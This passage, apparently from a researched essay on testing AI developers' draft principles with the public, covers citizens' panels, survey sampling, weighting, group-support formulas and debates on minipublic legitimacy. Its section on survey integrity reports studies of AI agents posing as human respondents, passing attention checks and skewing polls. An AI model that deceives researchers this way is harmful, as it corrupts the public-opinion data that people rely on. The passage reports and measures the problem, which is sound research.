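Voters passed Measure 73 anyway, with about 57 percent of the vote, well below the September figure. The researchers couldn't say how much of the fall came from the statement, because they had no definitive measure of how many people read it. The *Evaluation of the 2010 Citizens' Initiative Review*, written for the Oregon legislature, reports that a majority of voters remained unaware of the process and did not read the statements. Gastil puts awareness at just over 40 percent, and most of those people said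 they had read the statement. By this account, perhaps a quarter to a third of voters read it, so even a large effect on readers would be modest across the whole electorate.

The evidence on knowledge is much broader. *Deliberative panels as a source of public knowledge* (Gastil, Ársælsson and colleagues, 2023) combines survey experiments on 13 reviews held in five US states between 2010 and 2018, on subjects including taxes, housing, marijuana, nursing and labels on genetically modified food. In the month before each election, the researchers randomly varied what registered voters read, then asked them to judge factual claims about the measure as true or false. They excluded anyone who had already seen the official guide or the statement. Altogether, 10,872 people judged 82 claims.

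The team scored each answer from −2, for someone confident in a wrong answer, to +2, for someone confident in a right one. Reading the statement improved the average score by about 0.18 standard deviations, which is a small effect. The share of correct answers is easier to interpret:

| What voters read | Correct without the statement | Correct with the statement |
|---|---|---|
| All comparisons combined | 44% | 54–60% |
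| Official guide only, or citizens' statement only | 44% | 50% |
| Official guide only, or guide and citizens' statement | 49% | 60% |

The first row gives a range because the paper is inconsistent. Gastil and colleagues say that about 60 percent of answers were correct among people who saw the statement, but they also describe the gain as about 10 points, or 23 percent, which would raise the share from 44 percent to 54. The smaller gain is safer to rely on and is close to the 11 points in the last row.

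Readers learned some of the facts but not all of them. For 69 of the claims, the researchers had enough answers to detect a reasonably large effect. Readers were significantly more accurate on 33 of these and significantly less accurate on three. After a correction for testing many claims at once, 21 of the gains and none of the losses remained significant. Democrats and Republicans improved by similar amounts, so the page didn't inform only people who already liked what it implied. Readers with more faith in discussion among ordinary citizens learned somewhat more.

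Gastil has studied his own idea for years, which is a reason for some caution, but he and his colleagues also report a result unfavorable to it. Twelve of the 13 statements improved voters' accuracy. The exception was the first, on Oregon's Measure 73, which concerned mandatory minimum sentences. In 2017 Gastil had written that this statement did increase voters' knowledge. The earlier analysis may have scored knowledge differently. The statement clearly changed how people intended to vote, but by the later, more uniform measure, it didn't make them better informed.

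One explanation is that readers trusted the panel and followed it without absorbing the facts. Another is that the statement changed how they weighed their values, as the 2010 experiment also suggested. A voter may already know that a law would lengthen sentences, then read about a case in which 25 years would be grossly unfair and decide that she cares more about fairness than deterrence. A true-or-false quiz wouldn't detect that change. The two explanations have opposite implications for a developer, who would be getting the panel's judgment under the first and the voter's own under the second.

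A trial in Switzerland, where people vote on policy several times a year, provides evidence on this question. A citizens' panel studied a cantonal initiative on climate protection before the vote on June 18, 2023. The Zentrum für Demokratie Aarau (2023), a research center in the canton of Aargau, says the aim was an accessible, high-quality voting aid from one citizen to another. The Swiss Times' *No higher voter turnout after information from "Citizens' Council"* (2024) reports that the 21 members heard from experts, supporters and opponents and then approved a four-page flyer in simple language. The flyer left voters better informed about the proposal but did not raise turnout. The researchers published their full results in *Demoscan Aargau* (Heimann, Gut and colleagues, 2024).

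Turnout matters little to a developer, which can pay people to take part. The gain in knowledge matters more because it suggests that the American result doesn't depend on American voters having unusually little information. Swiss voters receive plenty of official material, and they still learned something from a short flyer from other citizens.

### Judging a rule without a campaign

Most of the 13 American experiments recruited voters through a commercial online panel, gave them something short to read and asked them questions. A developer could run an independent test of AI principles the same way. Most Oregon voters did not read the statements in 2010, but everyone in the developer's sample would see one. The finding that one page can correct some mistaken beliefs will probably apply to AI principles too.

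Each experiment also took place in the last month of a campaign, when voters had been hearing about the measure from advertisements, newspapers and neighbors. People judging AI principles would have no such campaign to learn from. Fenger (2026) surveyed the same voters repeatedly around four Danish referendums on the European Union and found that their knowledge of the proposals rose markedly during the campaigns. *The dynamics of public opinion in direct democracy campaigns*, a study of votes on ballot measures, also finds that campaigns increase knowledge and lead to more coherent choices, though the gains vary significantly from ballot to ballot.

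Hardly anyone campaigns about whether a chatbot should follow a company's instructions over a user's, so someone new to the question may have heard nothing about it before the survey. She could learn more from a good page than an Oregon voter did, because she starts out knowing less, but a slanted one could also mislead her more, because she has no other source to compare it with.

Oregon guards against slanted pages mainly by having the two sides question each other's claims in front of the panel. Opponents of a ballot measure have a strong reason to look for its worst consequences, and opponents of Measure 73 found some that its supporters had missed. A draft principle usually has no organized opponents. If the developer invites only its own staff and a few friendly academics to explain the clause, the panel may learn a lot in five days of hearings and still not hear the best objection.

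A developer would have to recruit people to argue against a clause. For the clause on calling the police whenever a user describes a serious crime, a victims' organization could argue in favor, and a defense lawyer could argue that frightened people will stop asking for help. The original participants who voted against the statement a clause is based on would also be good critics, since they have already explained what they dislike. Both sides would need equal time and money, and the right to question the developer's staff. It may be hard to find anyone to argue against a clause such as "be honest", but a critic could still argue that it is too vague to approve.

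Judging a rule for a chatbot also takes different facts from judging a ballot measure, where a panel can ask a budget office how much a tax would raise. Panelists need to know how the model would behave under the rule, such as how often it would refuse a harmless request or what it would say to the novelist who describes a murder. Usually only the developer can produce that evidence, so the panel would rely mainly on the proposal's author for expert information about it. Panelists should be able to try their own test cases on a model that follows the draft clause, and an outside group should run a larger set. The citizens' statement could then include a few of the answers, which would also help newcomers who can't tell from the wording what they are approving.

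Newcomers also have less at stake than voters in a referendum. An Oregon voter who approves a sentencing law may have to live with it. Someone in an online sample knows that a company will treat her answer as advice, if it uses it at all, so she has less reason to read carefully. Payment keeps people in the survey but can't make them care about the result. The company could give them a better reason to think by promising to drop any clause that fewer than, say, 60 percent approve, if it is willing to keep that promise.

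Finally, none of these studies measured whether reading a citizens' statement makes people's opinions more stable, and instability was the problem Converse found. People who answer factual questions correctly can still reverse their vote a month later. A developer could test this fairly cheaply by showing the statement to a random half of a new sample and asking everyone about the same clauses twice, two weeks apart. If those who read the statement change their answers less often than those who didn't, it has helped them form a view. The statement may make no difference for a rule against lying to users, because most people already had a view. For a rule about whose instructions come first, support might be 80 percent without the statement and 55 percent with it. In that case, the developer should publish both figures and use the second to decide whether the rule is ready.

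## Does a balanced sample speak for the public and its groups?

A new sample can give a misleading answer because of who is in it, even if the developer briefs it well and asks clear questions. The organizers balanced the sample that judged the Collective Dialogues policy on medical advice against the US census, but it was only 7 percent Hispanic, compared with 19 percent in the census. Its members were also much more excited about AI than Americans in general. The margin of error therefore doesn't cover all the uncertainty in the policy's 75 percent support, and support within any one group is even less certain.

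### How people get into a sample

In random sampling, a researcher draws names or addresses by chance from a list that covers nearly the whole population. Nobody can volunteer, and everyone on the list has a known chance of selection, so a standard formula can estimate how far the result is likely to be off by chance. The formula doesn't account for people who decline. If people who distrust technology companies throw away a letter about an AI survey, even a very large random sample will have too few of them.

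Quota recruitment is cheaper and faster. A company keeps a panel of people who have signed up to take surveys for money. The developer sets a target for each group, such as 120 women over 55, and admits volunteers until it meets every target. Most AI consultations that balance their samples by demographics do it this way. The sample then resembles the population on the traits the developer chose, but it still consists entirely of people who volunteered to take online surveys for money.

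Weighting corrects the balance after people have answered, by counting some of them more heavily than others:

weight = group's share of the population / group's share of the sample

A Hispanic participant in the medical dialogue would get a weight of 19 / 7, or about 2.7. Hispanic people would then have the right amount of influence on the total, but that influence would come from the answers of only about 70 people. Weighting also assumes that those 70 think like the Hispanic Americans who never joined a survey panel, and the data can't confirm that.

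Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* compares survey answers from 29,937 US adults with reliable figures from other sources. In the summer of 2021, researchers gave the same questionnaire to three online panels recruited by random sampling and to samples from three companies that use volunteers. The volunteer samples were about half as accurate. The randomly recruited panels were still less accurate for some groups, with average errors of 3.6 to 3.8 percentage points for young, Hispanic and Black adults and for people with no more than a high school education, one to two points higher than for other groups.

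NORC (2025), a survey research organization, warns that volunteer panels often match national totals closely but give less stable results for particular groups, where errors have reached 15 points. A developer that checks only the national total could easily miss these errors.

A sample can also be unrepresentative because it was balanced on the wrong traits. *Getting the Race Wrong*, a case study of polls of Black voters, describes an online volunteer poll in Philadelphia whose respondents were overwhelmingly college-educated, though most adults in the city are not. The respondents came from the right neighborhoods, so a quota for each neighborhood would not have corrected this.

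Enns and Marshall (2026), in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic*, argue that researchers should stop treating random selection as a sign that a survey is accurate. They work for Verasight, a company that sells both kinds of sample, so they have an interest in the answer. But their advice to judge each survey on its own record is sensible, and a developer can follow it by including a few questions whose national answers it already knows.

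### The skew in AI consultations

Konya and colleagues published an unusually frank comparison of their samples with the US population. These are some of the larger gaps in the group that judged the medical policy:

| Trait | US baseline | Medical sample |
|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | 19% | 7% |
| White | 58% | 66% |
| High school education only | 28% | 52% |
| No religion | 24% | 41% |
| More excited than concerned about AI | 10% | 31% |
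| More concerned than excited about AI | 52% | 26% |

The last two rows matter most, because people's attitude to AI strongly predicted their view of the policy. Support was 87 percent among participants who were more excited than concerned, 78 percent among those who felt both equally, and 54 percent among those who were more concerned. Pew's 2023 figures for those three attitudes were 10, 36 and 52 percent, with the rest giving no answer. Weighting the sample to match them gives:

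(10 × 87 + 36 × 78 + 52 × 54) / 98 ≈ 66 percent

Support falls by about nine points. Konya and colleagues say true support could be as much as 10 percent lower than they measured, if Pew's figures were accurate and still current and attitude to AI was the only thing that needed correcting.

The sample also had too many people who had stopped at high school, and they were less favorable than graduates. Weighting by education alone raises support to about 76 percent. Support among the same 1,000 people can therefore come out at 66, 75 or 76 percent, depending on which correction the developer applies. The developer should choose its weights before it sees the votes, because otherwise it will be tempted to pick the weights that produce the result it wants.

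Weighting also costs precision, since a few heavily weighted people can swing the total. A standard formula gives the size of an unweighted sample that would be equally precise:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

Weighting for attitude to AI gives a sample of 1,000 people the precision of an unweighted sample of about 700. That loss is reasonable because the weighting removes a nine-point error. But a trustworthy baseline for the weights is hard to find, because the census covers age and race but not attitudes to AI.

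A new sample can't reveal this skew if it is recruited from the same panel as the original participants. The people who shaped the medical policy and the people who judged it were all volunteers from Prolific, so the third vote could reveal a quirk of the first two groups but not one that Prolific's members share. A developer that drafts principles with people from one panel should test them with people from a different one.

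Sana and colleagues tried to draw a balanced panel from a skewed pool of 1,394 people who had rated chatbots' answers for a public dataset. They set US targets for ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. The largest panel that came within a tenth of every target had 145 members.

Many different panels of 145 would have met the targets, so the team drew one by lottery, using an algorithm also used to select citizens' assemblies. The algorithm makes the lowest individual chance of selection as high as possible, then the next lowest, and so on. An equal chance for everyone would have been 10.4 percent, but people from groups overrepresented in the pool had a lower chance.

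The team trained one language model on the panel's preferences and another on the whole pool's. A third model judged which one's answers better fitted the 75 clauses of Anthropic's 2023 public constitution, and it picked the panel's model in 62 percent of comparisons. A model trained on the preferences of all 1,394 people, weighted by their chance of selection, beat the unweighted whole-pool model in only 52 percent of comparisons.

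But a quota guarantees balance only on the traits it covers, and this panel's quotas didn't cover country. Only 56 of the 145 panelists were in the United States. The panel had American proportions of Protestants, widows and retirees, but many of them lived in Britain or elsewhere. Its model still beat one trained on 230 raters whom the dataset identifies as a representative US sample. Perhaps nationality makes little difference to these clauses, or perhaps the judge favored answers that were better in general. Either way, the result is weak evidence that the panel spoke for Americans.

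The Collective Intelligence Project describes the ninth round of Global Dialogues, its international consultations, as "not a nationally representative opinion poll". Participants came through Prolific and had reliable internet access, and 67 percent were under 35. The round had 1,103 people from 69 countries, an average of 16 per country, which is too few to show what any one nation thinks. The project also publishes an index of how representative each round is, and a developer that quotes a global result should include that round's index.

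### Answers from people who aren't there

Balancing assumes that the people in a sample are who they claim to be. Pew Research Center's *Appendix* (2026) to a study of online polls explains that volunteer panels pay a small reward for each survey, so some respondents rush through as many as they can without trying to answer truthfully. These bogus respondents disproportionately claim to be young or Hispanic, possibly because researchers are looking for such people. They have also tended to answer yes to yes-or-no questions, whatever the subject.

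A developer that asks "Do you support this clause?" will get extra approval from bogus respondents, mostly in groups that volunteer panels already measure badly. Mercer (2026) found in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* that removing suspect respondents generally improves the data, but no single method does so reliably. Asking people to approve a clause no sensible person would want, such as one telling the assistant to invent medical results, would at least show how many are saying yes to everything.

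Until recently, people did most of this cheating themselves. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that the researcher Leib Litman found people buying and selling worker accounts and trading tips on how to get into paid surveys. Many apparent bots turned out to be people in other countries who spoke little English.

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, showed that software could now answer online surveys while passing as a person. He gave an AI agent a prompt of about 500 words and an invented age, income, education and home state. The agent read each question, kept track of its earlier answers, and typed with realistic pauses and errors. It passed 99.8 percent of 6,000 standard attention checks. On a question with instructions for humans to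 type 17 and for language models to type the first digits of pi, it typed 17 every time. It could also follow an instruction to push a poll in a chosen direction.

Westwood's test showed what an agent could do but did not measure how often anyone used one. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that the debate confuses three things: a person who asks a chatbot for help with an answer, an agent that completes a survey after a person gives it the link, and an agent that operates inside a survey panel on its own. The last would have to build a believable account history and pass the platform's identity checks, which Westwood's test did not involve. The distinction is useful, although one co-author works for Prolific, another used to advise it, and the journal that had published Westwood's paper rejected the reply.

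Three attempts to measure the problem came out in 2026. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes one that Prolific paid for. That study flagged fewer than 1 percent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but around 16 percent of 400 from Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk). Westwood pointed out that Prolific had a financial stake in the result and had not let outsiders examine its detection tool.

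Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, offer a better test because they first tried their detection checks on 211 people who took the survey in person. They discarded checks that real people often failed and kept five that caught agents. Only 2.4 percent of the in-person participants failed any of the five. Across seven online platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6 percent on Prolific, which was not statistically distinguishable from the in-person rate, to 41 percent on MTurk. Some of the online respondents who failed may have been people who looked up answers or pasted text.

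The other study, *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), measured AI use directly by matching the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers, all of whom used ChatGPT at least weekly, with their records of 712,930 completed studies. About 68 percent had used it to help with a study at some point, but it had contributed to only 1 percent of their submissions. This helps to explain why published estimates vary so much. Westwood cites a survey in which 34 percent of Prolific participants said they had used AI for open-ended questions, but that figure includes even people who do so once a year.

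Of the 408 workers, 21 accounted for 64 percent of the assisted submissions. The true rate may be higher than 1 percent, since about three-quarters of the workers also used other AI services whose records the team did not have. However, choosing only frequent ChatGPT users probably raised the estimate.

For a new sample from a well-run panel, then, AI-generated answers are a small problem for the overall result. If they make up 1 percent of the votes, they can't move approval by more than one point. On a platform as bad as MTurk they could be decisive. In the worst case, where all the suspect respondents are agents and all of them approve, a clause that half of the real people support would score:

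0.59 × 50 + 0.41 × 100 ≈ 71 percent

AI agents may also be biased on questions about AI. At the end of their survey, Zhang and colleagues asked respondents to rate how ethical it was to use AI to complete surveys. The average rating was 2.47 among those who failed the tests and 1.04 among those who passed. On MTurk, the average fell from 2.33 to 1.22 after the team removed the suspect responses, and was then statistically indistinguishable from the average among in-person respondents.

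The usual safeguards against AI use are poorly suited to a vote on principles. Prolific's optional AI detector examines only open-ended answers, but about half of the AI-assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found involved choices, ratings or other restricted responses. Workers also had little to fear from being caught, since researchers approved payment for 99.6 percent of the assisted submissions. These included all 60 submissions with a payment decision where Sehgal's team could see that the instructions had banned AI.

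Posting an open link is riskier than using the better panels. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a 2025 survey that the researchers shared through clinics, social media and professional groups. They expected about 60 responses and had 32 after three weeks. In the fourth week the number jumped to 2,334, and they suspected AI had produced most of the responses.

AI answers can also hide disagreement between groups. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026), in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, note that these answers tend to vary less than people's, even when a model adopts different personas. Suppose that 80 percent of men and 70 percent of women support a clause, and that AI agents make up a fifth of the respondents in each group and approve it 90 percent of the time. The developer will measure 82 percent support among men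 and 74 percent among women, which understates the gap by two points and overstates women's support by four.

Using a model to simulate a balanced sample, instead of surveying people, can misrepresent the public and some of its groups. For Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026), researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 detailed profiles of survey members to imitate. Across nearly 300 questions, the simulated results differed from the human ones by an average of 12 points. The average error was about 15 points for Black adults and 16 for Republicans, so the method was least reliable for some of the groups that a developer would most want to check.

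Simulated respondents also agreed with each other too much and expressed too little uncertainty. Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026) reports that 98 percent of simulated Americans said China gained more than the United States from trade between them, 56 points more than the share of real Americans. *How synthetic respondents express certainty and factual knowledge* (2026), also from Pew, reports that when opinion questions offered "not sure", real people chose it 16 percent of the time and simulated respondents 4 percent. Newer models may do better, but a developer would need answers from real people to find out.

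Stricter identity checks would keep out more AI agents and impostors, but could also make the sample less representative. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, expect video monitoring and biometric checks to spread, and warn that undocumented workers, political minorities and others with reason to avoid a registry will be the most likely to refuse them. These problems don't favor the original participants over newcomers, because the original participants usually come from the same panels and have to write text as well as vote.

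### What the lowest group score means

The Collective Dialogues team also reported bridging support for each policy. With *N* groups instead of the peacebuilders' three, the formula becomes:

b = min(s₁, s₂, …, s_N)

Each *s* is one group's support for the policy. The team divided each sample by six traits into 19 groups, each with at least 100 people:

| Group | Medical advice | Wars and conflicts | Vaccines |
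|---|---|---|---|
| Age 18–24 | 72% | 86% | 83% |
| Age 25–34 | 72% | 82% | 80% |
| Age 35–44 | 75% | 78% | 73% |
| Age 45–54 | 81% | 82% | 82% |
| Age 55 and over | 74% | 79% | 77% |
| Men | 80% | 82% | 82% |
| Women | 70% | 79% | 75% |
| Christian | 78% | 82% | 76% |
| Other religion | 77% | 75% | 79% |
| Not religious | 70% | 81% | 81% |
| White | 75% | 81% | 78% |
| Black | 70% | 82% | 86% |
| Other race | 76% | 79% | 74% |
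| High school or less | 70% | 79% | 76% |
| College or bachelor's degree | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| Master's, PhD or equivalent | 79% | 85% | 77% |
| Democrat | 78% | 85% | 87% |
| Independent | 72% | 79% | 76% |
| Republican | 74% | 77% | 72% |
| **Bridging support** | **70%** | **75%** | **72%** |

The medical policy had 75 percent support overall and 70 percent in its least favorable groups. The lowest of 19 group scores will usually be well below the average even when the groups don't differ at all, so this gap doesn't by itself show that those groups liked the policy less than others did.

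The following is arithmetic, not data. Imagine 19 separate groups of 200 people, each drawn from a population in which exactly 75 percent support the policy. The standard error for each group is:

√(0.75 × 0.25 / 200) ≈ 0.031, or 3.1 percentage points

The lowest of 19 such results is on average about 1.84 standard errors below the true figure, so the expected minimum is 75 − (1.84 × 3.1), or about 69 percent. The team's minimum of 70 percent is slightly higher, so on its own it is not evidence of a divide.

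The real groups overlapped, since every participant belonged to one group for each trait, and they ranged in size from about 100 people to more than 600. Overlap makes the groups' scores move together, which tends to bring the expected lowest score closer to the average, while small groups push it further away. The 69 percent figure is therefore only a rough guide.

Comparing particular groups is more informative. Men supported the medical policy by 80 percent and women by 70 percent, with about 450 people in each group. The standard error of the difference is:

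√(0.8 × 0.2 / 450 + 0.7 × 0.3 / 450) ≈ 0.029, or 2.9 percentage points

A ten-point gap is about 3.5 standard errors, which chance alone would produce roughly once in 2,000 tries. The table allows 23 comparisons between groups defined by the same trait, and the probability of finding at least one gap this large by chance is about 1 in 100. Men were also more favorable than women to the other two policies. The gap on the medical policy is probably real, though it may reflect how men and women feel about AI rather than anything in the policy.

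Support for the medical policy was also 70 percent among Black participants, but there were only about 150 of them. Their score is less than 1.5 standard errors below 75 percent, so the gap could easily be due to chance. The developer has good reason to ask women what they disliked, but no firm evidence that Black participants disliked the policy more than others did. It should recruit more Black participants before drawing a conclusion.

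The minimum also depends on how many groups the organizers choose. In the imaginary example, the expected minimum would be about 72 percent with three groups of 200 people and about 67 percent with 100 groups of that size. A developer can make its policy look more widely accepted by reporting fewer groups, and it can't fairly compare its minimum with that of a study that reported a different number of groups.

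### Choosing how much each group counts

Konya and colleagues recognize that the minimum ignores the size of each group and lets the least favorable one decide everything. They propose a more general score, which is a weighted average of the groups' support. If *pⱼ* is a group's share of the population and *sⱼ* is its support for the policy, the score is:

R = (sum of wⱼ × sⱼ) / (sum of wⱼ), where wⱼ = pⱼ^β × e^(α(b − sⱼ))

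The parameter β controls how much a group's size affects its weight. At 1, groups count in proportion to their size, and at 0 they all count equally. The parameter α controls how much extra weight goes to groups with low support, with none given at 0. As α grows, the weight of every group with more than the minimum support shrinks toward zero, and the score approaches bridging support.

Suppose that a majority group makes up 90 percent of the public and a minority group 10 percent, and that a clause has 80 percent support in the majority and 40 percent in the minority. The same votes can produce very different scores:

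| Setting | What it favors | Score |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0, β = 1 | Every person counts equally | 76% |
| α = 0, β = ½ | Groups count by the square root of their size | 70% |
| α = 0, β = 0 | Every group counts equally | 60% |
| α = 5, β = 0 | Groups with low support count for more | 45% |
| α very large | Only the least favorable group counts | 40% |

The data don't show which row is right. People who see AI principles as ordinary legislation may prefer the first, since laws normally pass by majority vote. Those who worry that a company will impose the majority's habits on everyone may prefer the last, which effectively gives each group a veto. The middle settings are compromises, and a developer would struggle to explain to the public why it set α at 5 instead of 3.

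Konya and colleagues consider the choice an open question and say the answer may depend on the situation. My reading of the options is of little use unless the developer has to choose before it sees the votes, because otherwise it could pick whichever option makes this clause pass or fail. It should publish the formula, the pass mark and the list of groups in advance. If it also reported the raw support in each group beside the score, readers who prefer another setting could calculate the result themselves.

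### What the minimum hides

The table omits some groups because the team reported none with fewer than 100 people. It has no row for Hispanic participants, who made up 7 percent of the medical sample, or about 70 people. Most of them were presumably counted under "other race" with Asian and mixed-race participants, and 76 percent of that category supported the policy. If only half of the Hispanic participants had approved, higher support among the others in that row could have hidden this. Low support among Muslims or Jews could be hidden in the same way, since each group made up about 1 percent of the sample and they share a row with every other religion except Christianity.

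Results for single traits can hide a much larger disagreement between groups defined by two traits. Suppose a clause has 90 percent support among religious men and non-religious women but only 50 percent among religious women and non-religious men, and the four groups are the same size. Support would then be 70 percent among men, women, religious people and non-religious people. Bridging support would be 70 percent, even though half of the public belongs to a group that is evenly split. Quotas like those Sana and colleagues used have a related weakness, because they fix the share of women and the share of each religion but not the share of women within each religion.

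Support can also differ widely between groups even when it is high in all of them. Bridging support for the vaccine policy was 72 percent, the level among Republicans, while 87 percent of Democrats supported it. That gap is larger than the one between men and women on medical advice. A developer may reasonably adopt a policy that large majorities of both parties support, but it shouldn't describe the parties as equally supportive.

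Votes for and against don't measure how strongly people feel. If 70 percent of a group mildly prefer that a chatbot never discuss religion, and the other 30 percent rely on it to help them study scripture, a clause banning the topic gets 70 percent approval. The peacebuilders' rankings partly measured strength of feeling, and a developer could ask a similar question, such as which clause each person would most want to remove.

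The people a clause harms may not be one of the groups in the table. A clause requiring the assistant to refuse all questions about morphine doses would do most harm to families caring for a dying relative at home. If they make up 1 percent of every age, race and party, the clause could have 99 percent support in all 19 groups while every one of those families opposed it. A larger balanced sample would not change that. The developer has to work out who a clause would harm, recruit some of those people directly, and report their answers separately.

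### How many people each group needs

If a developer wants to say that about 70 percent of a group supports its draft, the number of people it needs in that group is:

n = 1.96² × 0.7 × 0.3 / (margin of error)²

The second and third columns below show how large a random sample of Americans would have to be to include that many Hispanic people, who are 19 percent of the population, or Asian people, who are 6 percent.

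| Margin of error | People needed in the group | Total sample, for a 19% group | Total sample, for a 6% group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 81 | about 430 | 1,350 |
| 5 points | 323 | 1,700 | about 5,400 |
| 3 points | 897 | about 4,700 | about 15,000 |

These margins apply to one group at a time. If the developer publishes margins for 19 groups and wants to be 95 percent sure that all 19 are right, it needs about 760 people in each group for a five-point margin.

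Claiming that *at least* 70 percent of a group supports the draft is harder, because the whole margin of error has to lie above 70 percent. A measured result of exactly 70 percent is about as likely to be too high as too low. A group that scores 75 percent needs 289 members to justify the claim, and one that scores 72 percent needs more than 1,900. The 70 percent scores that four groups gave the medical policy could not justify it, however many members those groups had.

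The developer can recruit extra members of small groups and then weight them down to their proper share when calculating the total, which is less wasteful than recruiting 5,400 people to reach 323 Asian Americans. The Collective Dialogues team paid about $6 to $8 per participant, so raising the number of Hispanic participants from 70 to 323 would have cost roughly $1,500 to $2,000.

Recruiting more people reduces random error but doesn't correct the error from recruiting the wrong people. Suppose that true support among Hispanic Americans is 67 percent, and that a tenth of the 323 people who call themselves Hispanic are bogus respondents who approve of everything. The developer will measure about 70 percent, with a five-point margin of error, and recruiting 3,000 more people in the same way would make it more confident in the wrong figure. For the small groups that matter most to a decision,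 the developer would do better to pay for a random-sample panel and check its results against those from the cheaper panel.

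## Whose approval do outsiders accept?

Even a well-run panel with enough people from every small group leaves out almost everyone the rules affect. For example, a nurse whose hospital uses a chatbot may never have joined a consultation or heard from a survey company. The developer might tell her that 88 percent of the original participants ratified its clause on medical advice, or that 75 percent of a new sample supported it. She might go along with a clause she dislikes because of either figure, but it isn't obvious that she should.

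### Lafont's objection

In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), Cristina Lafont argues against giving a minipublic the power to decide, because this would mean asking everyone else to defer to it blindly. In a reply to her critics, *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (Lafont, 2020), she clarifies that people defer blindly if they have no reason to expect the decision to match the one they would have made themselves with the relevant information. A voter who picks a candidate by tossing a coin defers blindly, but one who knows nothing about budgets and follows a party that shares her aims does not. Deference can be blind even when people believe the group is likely to find the correct answer, because that answer might still go against their values.

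The nurse has little reason to expect the original participants to decide as she would. In Anthropic's 2023 experiment, for example, the participants had recently discussed generative AI with friends or family. A new sample looks more promising because it resembles the public, but that also means it includes people who disagree with her. Lafont argues that unless a minipublic is unanimous, outsiders have no more reason to think they share the majority's values than the minority's.

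This seems too strong. If 75 percent of a representative sample support a clause after a briefing, someone we know nothing else about has a roughly three-in-four chance of supporting it after the same briefing. Lafont herself accepts that a citizen isn't deferring blindly if she follows majorities because a mathematical proof has convinced her that, under certain conditions, majority rule gets her what she wants most often.

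The nurse does know her own attitude to AI, though. If she is more concerned than excited, the relevant figure from the medical dialogue is the 54 percent support among people who feel the same way, which is barely more than half. She can make that comparison only if the developer publishes support by attitude to AI as well as the total.

Lafont also worries that people might copy a minipublic's decision. She imagines a proposal that wins 80 percent of the vote instead of 65 because citizens with no view of their own followed the minipublic's majority. The result would exaggerate how many people had been persuaded, and could badly damage the campaign against the proposal. A developer would create the same problem by telling a new sample that most of the original participants had approved a clause, so it should withhold that result until the new sample has voted.

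Her argument concerns laws, which a state can enforce against people who reject them. She says the majority owes those people a justification that takes their views seriously, even if it thinks they are entirely wrong. Someone who dislikes one chatbot's rules can often switch to another, so the objection is weaker against a consumer app than in the nurse's case, where the hospital chose the chatbot for her.

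### What a representative group can show

James Fishkin, the political scientist who developed Deliberative Polling, gives the best-known reply. In a Deliberative Poll, a random sample answers a questionnaire, studies balanced material, discusses it in small groups, questions experts and then answers the questionnaire again. Fishkin claims that the second set of answers shows what the public would think if it were informed.

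Fishkin cites a 2011 poll on whether Japan should replace its pay-as-you-go state pension with individual investment funds. Support fell from 69 percent before the discussions to 29 percent afterwards, as people considered the risk of investing for their own retirement. He says an outsider can learn why opinion changed and judge the reason, so she doesn't have to follow the result blindly. The government also has to decide somehow, and he sees no sense in preferring the opinions people held before they had thought about the question.

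This reply works only if the group is both representative and well informed. Volunteers who helped write a draft are rarely representative, though they may be well informed. People in a balanced sample need more than ten seconds on each clause to become well informed. The third group in the Collective Dialogues process came closer to meeting both conditions, though its members had a short lesson rather than a long weekend of discussion.

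Lafont (2017), in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, doubts that deliberating well and resembling the public can support each other as reasons to give a minipublic power. If it deserves power because it deliberates well, she asks why it must resemble the public. Experts might do better, and so might a group that included some foreigners or excluded anyone likely to be biased, as courts do when they select juries. If it deserves power because it resembles the public, that gives no reason to prefer its views after deliberation to the public's actual views. A supporter could answer that a good decision needs some of both. A developer can also avoid part of the dilemma by publishing support among briefed and unbriefed newcomers side by side.

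Lafont opposes letting minipublics make binding decisions, but thinks they can improve public debate. A passage from her book, quoted in Equality by Lot's *Lafont Proposes Institutionalized, Advisory Mini-publics* (2024), suggests that minorities could use a minipublic's considered opinion to challenge the current majority when the majority disagrees with it.

The consultations on AI principles have only advised, so they already meet her condition. But a minipublic that advises a parliament leaves the decision to elected politicians, whom voters can remove, while one that advises an AI company leaves it to the company's staff. The nurse has even less reason to think the staff share her values than to think a cross-section of the public does. Lafont's objection is a good reason not to describe either group's approval as the public's consent, but it doesn't justify a company deciding alone.

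### What people say they would accept

Lafont points out that surveys of what people find legitimate can't determine what is legitimate. A developer can still use them to learn whose approval is likely to reassure outsiders.

Involving a minipublic in a democratic decision seems to strengthen people's belief that the process was legitimate. *Mini-Publics, (Lack of) Representativeness, and Legitimacy Beliefs* reports an experiment with 1,308 people in which this effect could be substantial.

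To find out which features people want, Goldberg, Lindell and Bächtiger (2024), in *Empowered Minipublics for Democratic Renewal?*, surveyed 6,057 people in the United States, Ireland and Finland, with quotas for age, gender, education and region. Most respondents knew little or nothing about minipublics, so the team first showed them a video and a set of arguments about different designs. Each respondent then saw five pairs of imaginary minipublics that varied at random in nine features, and chose the better one from each pair. These are the main results:

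| Feature of the minipublic | Effect on the chance that people chose it |
|---|---|
| Makes binding decisions instead of advising officials | 4.1 points lower |
| Makes a recommendation that goes to a referendum, instead of advising officials | No clear difference |
| Includes politicians as well as citizens | 5.7 points higher |
| Selects members at random instead of taking volunteers | Higher |
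| Has more members | Higher |
| Reaches its conclusion by a clear majority instead of a narrow one | Higher |
| Reaches a conclusion the respondent agrees with | Higher |
| Weighs all interests carefully instead of deciding efficiently | No difference |

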